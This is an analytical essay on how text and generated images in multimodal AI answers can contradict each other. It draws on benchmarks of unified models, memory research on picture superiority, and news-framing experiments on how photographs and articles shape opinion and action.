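| Janus-Pro | 56.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| JanusFlow | 49.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Emu3 | 46.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Show-o | 10.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-Image | – | 6.5 | 48.4 |
| LongCat | – | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| VGT | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |

BAGEL's 0.2% is equivalent to full marks on about four of the 2,164 questions. One question asked why all the deer in an area had moved away. In text, BAGEL correctly chose option C, that the trees had died, but its image contained several lines of garbled capital letters.

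Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is transferring meaning from understanding to drawing, rather than writing letters in an image. They reason that if poor lettering were to blame, a model should do better at answering in an image on the questions whose answers it can copy well. Their main evidence is that, for most models, the scores for answering and copying were almost unrelated. For BAGEL, the correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

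This argument has a serious weakness. No unified model scored above about 11% for copying or much above 1% for answering in an image. When nearly every score is close to zero, the scores vary too little to show a correlation, a problem known as a floor effect. The lack of correlation therefore does not rule out that the same weakness causes both failures.

There is a better argument for the same conclusion. Suppose that BAGEL's only two difficulties were finding the answer and writing it down, and that they were independent. Treating the marks as probabilities, it should then score about

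0.77 × 0.113 ≈ 0.087

or 8.7%, when answering in an image. It actually scored about a fiftieth of that. UniLIP also fell well short of the same estimate. The calculation is rough, partly because the copying task used each distinct answer only once. Most of the nine tests are multiple-choice or true-or-false, so their answers are probably single letters or single words, and removing duplicates would leave mostly mathematics and computer code. That probably makes the copying task harder than the typical answer would require. BAGEL could copy a plain "C", for example, when it didn't have to solve the question about the deer. Something besides lettering is therefore probably wrong with BAGEL and UniLIP. For the other five, the scores are too low to tell.

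Qwen-Image scored 48% for copying and only 6.5% for answering. Poor lettering can't explain most of that drop, but the model had no text score in the test, so it may not have known many of the answers.

VGUBench also tests an unusual kind of picture. The hair picture needs no letters, so a model that can't spell may still draw hair convincingly. Jiang and colleagues didn't test closed models either, because they couldn't inspect how those models work.

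Wang and colleagues did test closed models, using pictures that mostly depict things rather than spell them out in words. Their test, GapEval, has 646 questions that a model can answer in writing or with a picture. A model might be given a picture of three ducks and two birds and asked to swap the numbers, first by writing "two ducks and three birds" and then by drawing them. An AI judge marked each answer right or wrong, and agreed with people on 92% of a sample.

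On the questions about world knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was right 94.6% of the time in text and 62.6% of the time in images, and right in both 59.2% of the time. The share of questions on which exactly one of the two was right is therefore

94.6% + 62.6% − 2 × 59.2% = 38.8%

The researchers paired two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini for text and GPT-Image-1 for images, and the same calculation gives 31% for the pair. In almost all of these cases the text was right and the picture was wrong. BAGEL showed the opposite tendency when instructed to edit a picture, carrying out 76% of the edits correctly but describing the result correctly only 59% of the time.

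### Posters that a model can draw but not describe

*Modal Aphasia* gives a clearer example of accurate pictures and inaccurate text. The researchers asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They drew up a list of requirements for each poster with another AI model's help and checked the results by hand. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements, and the descriptions failed 45%.

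In the poster for the second Harry Potter film, Harry holds a sword. ChatGPT drew the sword but wrote that he was holding a lit wand. It also described Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, none of whom appear on the real poster or in the drawing. Fabrications this large occurred only in the text. Asking the model to visualise the poster before describing it didn't solve the problem.

The choice of posters made a large gap more likely. *Modal Aphasia* chose images because they are famous and detailed, and when ChatGPT offered several drawings, the researchers kept the most accurate one. They excluded Gemini and Grok because neither could reproduce the posters. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a model can draw something it can't describe, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary subjects.

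Controlled experiments with two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, make the result more convincing. The researchers trained each model to draw 600 portraits of fictional people from their names alone. They adjusted only the weights of its language model, so anything learned about the faces had to be stored there. The models then drew the right eye colour, hair and accessories fairly reliably. But when they had to pick the same features from a list, they did little better than guessing, even though picking from a list is easier than describing a face freely.

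A second experiment used made-up words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. "Leamasifer", for example, meant a triangle. The models could draw combinations of these words they had never seen, so they hadn't just memorised whole images. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but it did worse than chance when it had to explain the made-up position words in text.

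So a model that writes and draws with one set of weights may still be able to draw something it can't describe in words. The researchers suspect that the training data is partly responsible, since a web page is more likely to show a film title with its poster than with a written description of the poster. If they are right, neither the text nor the picture is more reliable in general. The text may be more reliable for subjects that people mostly write about, and the picture for subjects that people mostly photograph or draw, but this doesn't help a user who doesn't know which kind of subject they have asked about.

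### The Telephone Game

Mollah and colleagues tested models with a version of the telephone game, in which a message gradually changes as players pass it on. A model draws a picture from a caption, writes a caption for the picture, draws again from the new caption, and so on. In one example, the first caption asked for a suitcase to the left of a banana, and by the fifth step the model no longer drew a convincing suitcase. In other examples, four clocks became many and a brown bus became yellow.

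To measure the drift, the researchers compared the result of each step with the original and averaged over all steps:

MCD = (1/G) × (S(1) + S(2) + … + S(G))

S(g) is the average similarity to the original at step g, and G is the number of steps. MCD stands for "mean cumulative drift", but a higher value means less meaning was lost. The test covered seven systems, with 400 images and their captions as starting points. BAGEL lost the least meaning. When the chain began with a caption, the similarity between BAGEL's later captions and the original ended at around 0.65, while VILA-U's fell below 0.40.

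Some of this drift is harmless. A caption can't mention everything, so if it leaves out the colour of a bus, the model can make it yellow, and no step contradicts the one before. The game shows how much meaning is lost over repeated conversions, but a single illustrated answer usually involves only one, from words to picture.

The chessboard example in the same paper is closer to the hair answer. BAGEL looked at a picture of a chess position and correctly answered that White was winning, but when it had to draw a position where White was winning, it produced a generic chessboard that didn't match. This is a single example, and recognising an advantage is much easier than inventing a legal position that has one. But when people rated single conversions by BAGEL, about 10% of the cases also combined good understanding with a bad picture, and none showed the reverse.

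### Whether one model is more consistent than two

If contradictions between text and image came mainly from joining separate parts, a single model should agree with itself better than two models agree with each other. Chung and colleagues tested this with 1,000 images. In one test, a model described an image in words, and then either the same model or a different one drew a new image from the description. Yes-or-no questions about the original measured how much survived. Working alone, Chameleon preserved 53.9% of the answers, Emu3 58.6% and VILA-U 62.2%. A pair of specialists, LLaVA for the description and Flux for the drawing, preserved 61.8%. These results give little support to the idea that building one model is enough to prevent contradictions, though the differences are small and a skilled pair of specialists can beat a weak single model without any special agreement between them.

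GapEval's results support the same conclusion. The benchmark combines them into a gap score from 0 to 100, where lower is better, and the pairing of GPT-5-mini with GPT-Image-1 had the lowest score, 50.6. However, *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* explains in its appendix that the score also rises when a model fails in both forms, so a low score reflects competence as well as consistency.

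The same researchers tried to change what a model knows by training only one of its abilities. In one experiment, they swapped the names of about 50 pairs of ordinary objects, such as boat and car. They trained OmniGen2 and Show-o either to name the objects in pictures or to draw them from their names, then tested both. (BAGEL completely lost one ability when they trained only the other, so they had to train both together.) Training one ability often had little effect on the other, and the old knowledge tended to persist. A developer who trains a chatbot to write that no study supports the hair supplement may therefore find that it still draws the supplement working.

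## What people notice and remember from pictures and words

Someone who reads the hair answer today may not need it until next month, when they see the supplement in a shop. If they remember only the picture by then, they can't use the sentence about missing studies to correct it. People usually remember pictures better than words, which psychologists call the *picture superiority effect*. The effect is often large, but its size depends on what the pictures look like, and most of the experiments tested memory for single pictures and single words.

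### Ten thousand photographs

In 1967 Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each. He then showed them pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and asked which one they had seen before. They chose correctly 98% of the time, according to *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (Standing, 1973). In similar tests people scored 90% with single words and 88% with short sentences.

These scores make the gap look smaller than it was, because someone who has forgotten an item still has an even chance of guessing right. Standing corrected for guessing in his own experiments. If S is the number of items shown, T the number of test questions and E the number of errors, the estimated number of items remembered is

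M = S × (T − 2E) / T

The formula subtracts E twice because there is, on average, one lucky guess for every wrong guess. With this correction, Shepard's 98% for pictures becomes 96%, and his 90% for words becomes 80%.

Standing's largest experiment used 10,000 photographs. Students saw 2,000 a day for five days, each for five seconds, and made an average of 27.2 errors on 160 test pairs. The estimate is therefore

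10,000 × (160 − 54.4) / 160 = 6,600 photographs remembered.

Only five students took part in this version, but students who saw smaller sets also remembered pictures better than words. Two days after seeing 1,000 items, they remembered about 615 words, 770 ordinary photographs (such as a dog) or 880 striking ones (such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth). An image of a bald man whose hair has grown back is probably closer to the striking photographs.

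Because choosing between two pictures might be an easy test for pictures, Standing also had students pick out the old item from as many as 32, and in another experiment had them recall items in words. Pictures kept their advantage in both experiments. However, one unusual participant remembered large sets of words and photographs about equally badly, and people in general retrieved words faster than pictures.

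People can also recognise a picture without remembering what it implied. In an earlier experiment with 2,560 photographs, described in *Perception and memory for pictures*, Standing, Conezio and Haber found that people recognised over 90% of them, and that reversing the photographs for the test reduced recognition only slightly. A reversed hair picture would show a man going bald, and someone could recognise it immediately but still be unsure which way the change went.

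### Why pictures are easier to remember

The best-known explanation is Allan Paivio's *dual coding* theory. As Oates and Reder summarise it, a picture brings its name to mind, so people store both an image and a word. A word doesn't automatically bring a picture to mind, so people often store only the word. Either code can lead to recall on its own. If the image does so with probability p and the name with probability q, and the two are independent, the chance of recalling the picture is

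1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p and q are both 0.5, the probability of recall is 0.75 with two codes, compared with 0.5 with one. Paivio and Kalman Csapo tested the idea in 1973 by asking people to imagine the things that words named. The advantage of pictures disappeared, as expected if imagining gave the words a second code too.

Dual coding theory also predicts that people remember concrete words better than abstract ones, because concrete words are easier to imagine. If the theory is right, readers of the hair answer would remember regrown hair better than "no study has shown," which describes the absence of something and gives them very little to picture.

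The main rival explanation is *distinctiveness*. Printed words look rather alike because they share the same few letters, whereas pictures can differ in almost any way. If this is why people remember pictures better, pictures that resemble each other should lose their advantage. Nelson, Reed and Walling tested this with 256 students in *Pictorial Superiority Effect* (1976). Each student learned eight pairs, in which either a simple drawing or its name went with an unrelated word. In some sets, the drawings looked as different as possible, such as a car, a lamp and a sheep. In others, they had nearly the same outline, such as a screwdriver, a nail and a pencil. The table shows the average number of errors students made while learning the pairs.

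| Drawings and time per pair | Errors with drawings | Errors with their names |
|---|---|---|
| Different, 1.1 seconds | 20.8 | 33.6 |
| Different, 2.1 seconds | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| Similar, 1.1 seconds | 40.3 | 29.8 |
| Similar, 2.1 seconds | 16.0 | 14.5 |

When the drawings looked alike and went by quickly, students did clearly worse with drawings than with words. At the slower speed, there was no reliable difference. Most students also said they had not consistently named the drawings while learning, which fits poorly with a theory in which the name supplies the second code.

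More recent experiments have changed the look of the words instead. Psychologists printed words in varied fonts, sizes and colours, and found that people recognised them about as well as black-and-white drawings. When the drawings all lay horizontally and had a similar outline, people recognised the words better. Dual coding doesn't easily explain this, because an unusual font gives people no obvious reason to picture what the word names. Follow-up experiments extended the results to free recall, where dual coding had seemed strongest. The unusual fonts may have made people look harder at the words, but that wouldn't explain why drawings lose their advantage when they look alike.

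Yan, Roberts and Bainbridge (2025) found in *Challenging dual-coding theory* that people with aphantasia, who lack mental imagery, still remember pictures better than words. Dual coding could still account for this if such people store visual information without being able to call up an image. But distinctiveness explains more of the results, at least for recognition.

The two theories lead to different expectations about chatbots. If distinctiveness matters most, the hair picture is easier to remember because it stands out from the uniform text around it, but this advantage should shrink if every answer comes with a picture in the same glossy style. Someone who has seen twenty generated before-and-after pictures may not remember which product went with which picture. Nobody in these experiments saw a picture with a sentence that contradicted it, so the results can't show how much of each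 a viewer would remember.

### A light and a tone

People can't remember what they never noticed, and seeing one thing can keep them from noticing a sound. Frank Colavita reported a well-known experiment showing this in 1974. *The Colavita Visual Dominance Effect* (2012) describes the usual version. Participants press one key for a light, another for a tone, and both keys when the two come together, as fast as they can. Typically 40% of trials have only a light, 40% only a tone, and 20% both. Participants respond accurately to the single signals, but on some of the combined trials they press only the key for the light.

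How often people respond only to the light when a light and a tone are presented together depends a great deal on the instructions. Hirst, Cragg and Allen report in *Vision dominates audition in adults but not children* that participants in early studies gave light-only responses on 38% to 98% of these combined trials. But those participants were supposed to respond to whichever signal they recognised first, so they may have heard the tone too. In later studies that asked participants to press both keys, the range was 0.9% to 12.1%. In one experiment with a separate key for combined signals, participants responded only to the light on 10.3% of combined trials and only to the tone on 2.4%. When the light came a twentieth of a second after the tone, the two rates no longer differed significantly.

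Hirst and colleagues combined 70 experiments and found a fairly large average effect in adults (0.76 standard deviations) and no reliable effect in children aged six to twelve. The adult figure means that light-only responses were consistently more common than tone-only ones, not that adults missed most of the tones.

In a variant that comes closer to a contradiction, participants pressed one key if they saw or heard a dog, another if they saw or heard a cat, and both if both animals were present. When a picture of one animal came with the sound of the other, they missed the sound about 10 percentage points more often than the picture.

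This result does not apply directly to the hair answer, because people see a written sentence too. It is more relevant to an assistant that speaks its answer while showing a picture. Even then, viewers expect both speech and a picture, and in the laboratory the effect disappeared when lights and tones came together on 90% of trials. A listener also has several seconds to take in a spoken sentence, whereas the Colavita task measures responses made in a fraction of a second.

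### Combining two estimates

People don't always miss one of two signals. They can also combine them. Ernst and Banks, in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. ("Haptic" means "by touch".) The judgments closely followed a weighted average:

s = w_V × s_V + w_H × s_H

Here s_V is the height according to sight, s_H is the height according to touch, and the weights w_V and w_H add up to 1. Each weight depends on how reliable that sense is. If σ_V and σ_H measure how much repeated estimates by sight and by touch vary, then

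w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²)

Suppose that the ridge looks 56 millimetres high and feels 52, and that estimates by sight vary by 1 millimetre and estimates by touch by 2. Sight then gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the combined estimate is

0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 52 = 55.2 millimetres.

The combined estimate varies by only about 0.9 millimetres, less than either sense alone. Ernst (2006) lists this as one of two advantages of having two sources of information. The other is that one sense can still provide information when the other fails. The formula gives sight no built-in priority. If blur made visual estimates vary by 4 millimetres, the weight of sight would fall to 0.2 and touch would dominate.

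The same formula doesn't explain belief well. A viewer who reads that no study supports the supplement, sees thick hair, and concludes that it "probably helps a little" seems to have averaged the two. But the formula needs two estimates of the same quantity, and the sentence about missing studies doesn't estimate how much hair will grow. The formula would also give a sharp picture a high weight because it lets people judge precisely how much hair the man has, even though a picture of an invented man is no evidence about the supplement. Finally, this version of the formula assumes that errors in the two estimates are independent, which is doubtful when one chatbot produces both.

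The rule has limits even for sight and touch. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that earlier studies found people combined the two senses nearly optimally when they saw and felt things in the same place. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, found that people necessarily fuse cues within a single sense but not cues from different senses. If people can keep sight and touch separate, they can presumably do the same with a picture and a sentence, provided they notice that the two disagree.

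### News footage that doesn't match the narration

Television news resembles an illustrated answer more than lights or ridges do, because a report combines statements and pictures about the same subject. The pictures often match the words poorly. For example, a station may show people walking down a street during a report on unemployment figures because it has no better footage.

Drew and Grimes (1987), in *Audio-Visual Redundancy and TV News Recall*, showed college students news stories in which a narrator spoke over footage. They varied how closely the footage matched the narration, then tested memory for both. When the match was close, students remembered more of the narration and understood the stories better. When it was poor, they remembered less of the narration and more of the footage.

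One explanation for the weaker memory of the narration is that people have limited attention. Matching footage helps viewers follow the narration, while unrelated footage gives them something extra to make sense of, which takes time away from listening. The stronger memory for the pictures has at least two possible explanations. The mismatch may have drawn attention to the footage, or viewers of matching footage may have had less need to look at it carefully because the narrator was already telling them what it showed.

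This suggests that a badly matched picture could make the correct text harder to remember, even before anyone draws a false conclusion from the picture. The effect is probably weaker for written answers, because a puzzled reader can reread a chatbot's sentence, whereas a narrator's sentence is gone once spoken. The hair picture also fits its subject so well that, unlike footage that is obviously unrelated, it may not feel like a mismatch. Viewers might then remember both the picture and the sentence without noticing that they conflict.

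Pictures that match their text help people learn. *Teaching the science of learning* explains that illustrations can be particularly helpful when an idea has several parts and the reader knows little about it. But such readers, like the user who asked about bicycle gears, would struggle to spot a wrong illustration.

### Lesley Stahl's report on Reagan

Journalists often illustrate the power of pictures with a story from the 1984 US presidential campaign. President Reagan's staff carefully controlled his public appearances. The Nation's *Beloved by the Media* describes how he stood before flattering backdrops, too far from reporters for them to ask questions. Lesley Stahl of CBS criticised this image-making in a five-minute report, which she illustrated with the same images. Richard Darman, Reagan's deputy chief of staff, said the emotional pictures overwhelmed her words and so helped Reagan.

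In *Debunking a myth* (2000), the political scientist Stephanie Larson re-examines the report and rejects the lesson that reporters are at the mercy of politicians with appealing images. She argues that the narration supported the message of the pictures, because it openly acknowledged Reagan's strengths and made only vague criticisms. *The Power of Campaign Pictures*, a Dickinson College press release about the article, adds that there is "scant evidence" that the pictures outweighed the words. If Larson is right, the most famous example of pictures outweighing words may hardly involve a contradiction.

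Even a harsher narration wouldn't have made the anecdote good evidence. Darman was giving his opinion of how other people would react, and he had an interest in saying that the criticism had failed. Testing the pictures' effect would have required showing the report to one group of viewers, playing only the sound to another, and comparing their opinions of Reagan. The anecdote still had consequences. Larson thinks that television journalists became too negative because they were trying to make up for the supposed power of the pictures.

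### Remembering a picture without believing it

Better memory for pictures could still affect belief indirectly. Suppose that after a month 80% of viewers remember the hair picture and 50% remember the sentence, and that remembering one makes no difference to remembering the other. Then

0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

so 40% of viewers remember the picture without the sentence that corrected it. But some of these people will also remember that a chatbot invented the man, and others never thought that hair supplements work. The experiments on memory didn't ask what people believed, and a good memory for a picture is compatible with any answer. Standing's students could remember the dog with the pipe without concluding that dogs smoke.

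## News photographs and articles that point in different directions

Researchers who study news have looked beyond memory. They have asked people what they think of a subject, and what they would do about it, after reading an article beside a photograph that points the other way. Real news contains many such pairs. Reynolds (2022), in *Heatwaves are dangerous*, describes an analysis of how news sites in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK covered the heat waves of 2019. Fewer than 1% of the articles had a positive tone, but almost a third of the images did. The *Daily Mail* illustrated a report on three deaths with a young woman in a fountain, wearing a T-shirt with the words "hotter than wasabi". (The sample was fairly small, at roughly 250 pieces according to Nieman Lab.)

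Few of these articles strictly contradict their photographs, because the same hot day can be deadly for some people and pleasant for others. Both can be accurate while emphasizing different sides of a subject, which communication researchers call different *frames*. Most of the experiments below also pair different frames, so they show which emphasis readers adopt but give only indirect evidence of which claim readers would believe if one had to be false.

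### Victims and militants

In *A clearer picture* (2015), Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues tested how much the photograph and the article each contribute. They showed 1,082 American adults news about the conflict in the Central African Republic, which they chose because it had received little coverage. One photograph showed victims of the fighting, and another showed belligerent militants. One article stressed the obligation to protect the victims, another stressed the risks of intervening, and a third left out the wording that favoured either position. Some participants saw only a photograph, for ten seconds. Others saw only an article, or an article with a photograph, for at least 30 seconds.

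Participants then rated their support for military intervention on a scale from one to seven. They also rated how likely they were to discuss the conflict, donate money, sign a petition and join a protest. In the table, "victims" means the photograph of victims or the article about protecting them, and "militants" means the photograph of militants or the article about the risks. A difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than about 5% of the time.

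| Comparison | Measure | Victims | Militants | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs alone | Support for intervention | 4.43 | 4.09 | Yes |
| Photographs alone | Intention to act | 3.16 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Articles alone | Support for intervention | 4.66 | 4.57 | No |
| Articles alone | Intention to act | 2.92 | 3.17 | No |
| Articles, shown with a photograph | Support for intervention | 4.66 | 4.43 | Yes |
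| Photographs, shown with an article | Intention to donate | 2.92 | 2.60 | Yes |

Photographs shown alone influenced people's support for intervention, but articles shown alone did not. When people saw both, the article influenced their support and the photograph had no detectable effect on it. The photograph did influence their intention to donate, while the article had no significant effect on that intention.

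Powell and colleagues suggest that the photograph drew readers into the article, whose text then shaped how they interpreted the conflict, while the emotions the photograph aroused made them more willing to act. If images and text in chatbot answers had the same separate effects, someone could read the hair answer, correctly tell a friend that the supplement is unproven, and buy it anyway.

### Whether text shapes opinions and pictures shape actions

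This experiment's results support a weaker claim than "text drives opinion and images drive action", which is close to how its abstract summarises them.

The effects are small, as Powell and colleagues acknowledge. Among readers who also saw a photograph, a randomly chosen reader of the victims article would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the risks article about 56% of the time, given how widely the ratings varied. If the articles had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The photograph's effect on donating was about as small.

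When the photograph came with an article, it had no significant effect on the four actions taken together. The p-value was .14, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 14% of the time. The photograph did have a significant effect on donating (p < .01). Testing four actions separately makes a false positive more likely, but the donating result remains significant after a simple correction for this.

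It is also unclear whether photographs alone had more effect than articles alone. Only 59 and 54 people read the two framed articles without a photograph, about half as many as saw each photograph without an article. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the articles' effect on support runs from about −0.3 to 0.5 points. That range includes the 0.34 points by which the photographs changed support, so the articles may have had as large an effect. When Powell and colleagues compared the two effects directly, the difference was not significant for support (p = .39). It was significant for intention to act, but partly because people who read about the risks were, unexpectedly, slightly more willing to act than people who read about the victims.

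The results for articles with photographs are averages over matched and mismatched pairs, so they could hide an effect of the mismatch itself. For example, an ill-fitting photograph might have made readers suspicious of the article. The article's influence would then have depended on which photograph came with it, but Powell and colleagues found no sign of this (p = .31). However, their mismatched pairs gave readers little reason for suspicion, since a country at war can easily have both suffering victims and dangerous militants.

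The same researchers later repeated the experiment with real money in *Framing fast and slow* (Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2019). In this version, 1,340 Americans saw the same photographs and articles together. Each received a 35-cent bonus and could donate any part of it to the Red Cross. Some had to listen to piano notes while they read and click whenever a note was higher than the one before, which left them less attention for the news. Others expected to defend their opinions in an online debate afterwards.

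This time the photograph influenced opinion, even beside an article. People who saw the photograph of the victims supported intervention more than people who saw the one of the militants, though the difference was barely significant (p = .048). The article's influence depended on attention. Among participants with no extra task, those who read about the victims were more supportive than those who read about the risks, but the articles made no difference among those listening to piano notes. If pictures drive action, the photograph's effect on donations should have been the clearest result, but it narrowly missed significance (p = .071).

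A second experiment in the same paper showed 1,249 Dutch adults news that presented refugees as either victims or intruders. Distracted participants were more likely to choose to donate if they saw the photograph of a victim, but the photograph made no difference among the others. Neither the photographs nor the articles had an overall effect on opinions about refugees. Only 127 people chose to donate, so the result for distracted participants depends on a few dozen decisions.

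### The same words beside different photographs

Some older experiments kept the article constant and changed only the photograph. Gibson and Zillmann published two, one with Sargent in 1999 and one on their own in 2000. According to Powell and colleagues' summary, changing the photograph changed how readers perceived the issue and what they later recalled of the pictures. In 2001, Zillmann, Knobloch and Yu found that photographs had a more modest role, attracting attention and helping readers remember the accompanying text.

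If two groups read the same article with different photographs and reach different opinions, the photographs must have caused the difference. But this design can't show whether photographs affect opinions more than words do, because the words stay the same.

Caprini (2024), in *Visual Bias*, used this design with political news. She first used computer vision software to label the contents of around 300,000 news photographs published by American outlets, to find how the two political sides' photographs differed. In coverage of the Black Lives Matter protests, for example, Republican-leaning outlets more often showed fire and explosions, while Democratic-leaning outlets more often showed protest signs and armed police. She then showed 2,000 Americans short news previews, like those on social media, on five issues. Everyone saw the same politically neutral text, with a photograph that was typical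 of Republican-leaning outlets, typical of Democratic-leaning outlets, or neutral.

People who saw the Democratic-leaning photographs wanted to cut police budgets by 3.8 percentage points more than people who saw the Republican-leaning ones. They also gave President Biden a 2.0-point higher chance of reviving the nuclear deal with Iran, and thought inflation was 2.4 points more likely to return to its pre-pandemic level within a year. Opinions of the early response to COVID-19 differed by a similar amount, but not significantly. There was no difference on the new Juneteenth holiday. The Republican-leaning photographs accounted for most of the change in the three significant results. Responses to the Democratic-leaning photographs did not differ significantly from responses to neutral ones on any issue.

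The questions about Iran and inflation are particularly relevant to chatbots because they are about what people expect to happen rather than which policy they prefer. A photograph contains little evidence about next year's inflation, but it still shifted people's forecasts slightly.

Caprini also estimates that, on three issues, the choice of photograph changed opinions more than reading the preview did. This comparison is doubtful because she treats the distance between the average answer and the middle of the scale as the effect of the preview. People who already supported the Juneteenth holiday would have answered well above the middle without reading anything. A fair comparison would have needed a group that answered the same questions without seeing a preview. She cautions that her results don't show that pictures generally outweigh words, and notes that she never tested partisan text.

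A photograph can suggest an answer when the text is neutral, but in one experiment on heat waves the text was explicit about the danger. In *Positive images of heat waves reduce worry about extreme heat*, Mosallaei, Thomas-Walters and colleagues gave 3,960 American adults a message saying that extreme heat is harmful and that climate change has made it much more likely. The accompanying photograph showed people with signs of heat exhaustion, people walking or sitting in the sun, or people enjoying themselves at a beach or pool. With either of the first two kinds of photograph, the message made people more worried about heat waves and more convinced that climate change is making them more likely. With the beach or pool photographs, it had no significant effect on either.

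This is one of the closest parallels to the hair answer in research on news, because the text made a factual claim and a cheerful picture apparently kept it from having its usual effect. The beach photographs resemble the cheerful family in the drug advertisement, which can weaken a warning without contradicting it. A picture of a swimming pool does not imply that the climate is stable, and the readers did not form a new false belief. The hair picture could do harm both by distracting viewers from the sentence and by implying a claim of its own.

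The heat-wave results also reverse the supposed division between opinions and actions. The photographs' emotional tone influenced what people believed, but according to Rutgers, where Mosallaei studied, it did not affect whether they said they would share the message.

### A voiceover that contradicts the pictures

*Do You See What I See?*, an earlier paper by Mosallaei and Lauren Feldman (2024), summarises previous research as suggesting that people follow the picture when it doesn't match the words. The 2015 experiment on the Central African Republic is an exception for opinions, and an experiment with video found a much stronger exception.

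*Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* (Maj and Lewandowsky, 2020) describes an experiment in which 603 students at a Polish university watched a two-and-a-half-minute report about an invented mayoral candidate. A narrator described him favourably, unfavourably or in mixed terms. In most versions, photographs or short lines of text (tickers) also appeared occasionally for about five seconds each. For example, a ticker might call him a good or a bad sportsman, and the equivalent photographs showed a triumphant athlete or one lying on the ground. Unlike the news frames above, many of these combinations were real contradictions, because the narration and the additions described the same qualities in opposite ways.

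When the narration conflicted with the added photographs or tickers, the students followed the narrator. With favourable narration, they rated the candidate 0.94 points above the average for videos without additions when the additions were also favourable, and 0.98 points above it when they were unfavourable. With unfavourable narration, they rated him about 0.9 points below that average whatever the additions were. The students also answered questions about specific qualities, such as whether he had been a good student. In the contradictory versions, 63% of their answers agreed with the narrator and 8% with the photographs or tickers. Most of the rest were undecided.

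Maj and Lewandowsky point out that the narration had an advantage over the additions. It ran throughout, while the additions appeared briefly and during less important scenes. The photographs came from public databases and presumably showed other people, so a student could see a fallen athlete without concluding anything about the candidate. A generated picture that stays on the screen while a voice assistant speaks would have a better chance of competing with the words.

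The photographs and tickers mattered most when the narrator's description was mixed. Overall, flattering photographs raised the candidate's ratings and unflattering ones lowered them. The tickers had the opposite effect, perhaps because viewers were suspicious of open praise for a politician. Viewers apparently sometimes resist a claim in words that they would not resist in a picture, as Messaris suspected of the advertisement comparing Obama to celebrities.

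### What might explain the differences

Pictures may have more influence when the words leave a question open. That would explain why photographs made a difference beside Caprini's neutral previews and the Polish narrator's mixed description, but not when the narrator took a clear side. If so, a picture should have more influence beside "no study has shown that the supplement regrows hair" than beside "the supplement does not regrow hair". But in the 2015 experiment, the photographs influenced opinion no more beside the balanced article than beside the others, and in the heat-wave experiment, the photographs mattered even though the text was explicit.

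The outcome that researchers measure probably matters too, but "opinion" and "action" are broad categories. Opinions can be judgments about what a government should do, such as support for a military intervention, or beliefs about facts, such as a forecast of inflation. Donating to victims and sharing a post are both actions, but pity is a better reason to donate than to share. Someone deciding whether to buy a hair supplement has to judge whether it works and is worth the money, and none of these experiments measured a decision quite like that.

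Emotion may explain some of the results for donations. Among people in the 2015 experiment who saw only a photograph, those who saw the victims felt more sympathy, and people who felt more sympathy were more willing to support intervention and to act. When an article came with the photograph, anger was linked to intended actions in a similar way. Powell and colleagues measured these emotions but did not manipulate them, so people who were already inclined to help may simply have reported stronger feelings. If news photographs do influence people through emotion, the findings will apply poorly to many of the pictures that chatbots draw, such as a diagram of bicycle gears, which can mislead people without making them feel anything.

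What readers already know may have opposite effects on how much words and pictures influence them. Among people who read an article without a photograph in 2015, only those who considered themselves well informed about the conflict were influenced by its frame. They were 0.6 points more supportive after reading about the victims than after reading about the risks. The photographs' influence did not depend on knowledge in this way. Caprini likewise found no clear link between what people said they knew about an issue and how much its photograph influenced them. Rutgers reports that the images in the heat-wave experiment had more influence on people who had never been through a heat wave.

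Together these results suggest that people who know little about a subject may learn less from the text while still being influenced by the picture. This would be a problem for chatbot users, who tend to ask about things they don't know. But participants' knowledge was not randomly assigned, so other differences between well-informed people and the rest might explain the results.

Time and attention are easier to test, and the piano notes were a test of them. In the American experiment, distraction removed the article's influence on opinion, and in the Dutch one it gave the photograph an influence on donating. Neither experiment showed both effects, so they only partly support the idea that hurried readers rely on pictures. *Multimodal news framing effects* (Powell, 2017) compared articles to videos of about 50 seconds on the same subject. When the words and pictures in each matched, the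 923 Dutch participants were more willing to help refugees after reading an article (2.95 out of 7) than after watching a video (2.49). Readers also reported thinking more deeply about the story. Whether the news presented refugees as victims or as intruders made no significant difference to opinions or intentions, possibly because people in the Netherlands had already heard so much about the subject.

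All of these experiments made people look at the material, and some forced them to stay on the page long enough to read it. Chatbot users can skip the text, look at the picture and leave. If the text's influence depends on attention, laboratory experiments will tend to overestimate its influence in ordinary use.

The clarity of the picture also matters. Powell and colleagues used pilot tests to choose photographs that conveyed the intended frame, and in the heat-wave experiment some negative photographs worked much better than others. Mosallaei and Feldman add that whether an image matches its text is partly subjective. If some readers see no mismatch in a pair that the researchers labelled mismatched, the average will understate how the other readers react. The hair picture is less open to interpretation than most news photographs because viewers know the before-and-after convention so well,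 so it could have a stronger effect than a street scene beside an article about inflation. But viewers who know that a chatbot invented the man have a reason to discount the picture that newspaper readers don't normally have, since a news photograph usually records something that happened in front of a camera.

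## Charts whose titles disagree with the data

Readers can check a chart's bars against the numbers printed on them, whereas judging whether a photograph fits its article is partly a matter of opinion. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream, using charts that compared it with earlier models. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that one chart had a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%, and bars of the same height for 69.1% and 30.8%.

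### What the heights should have been

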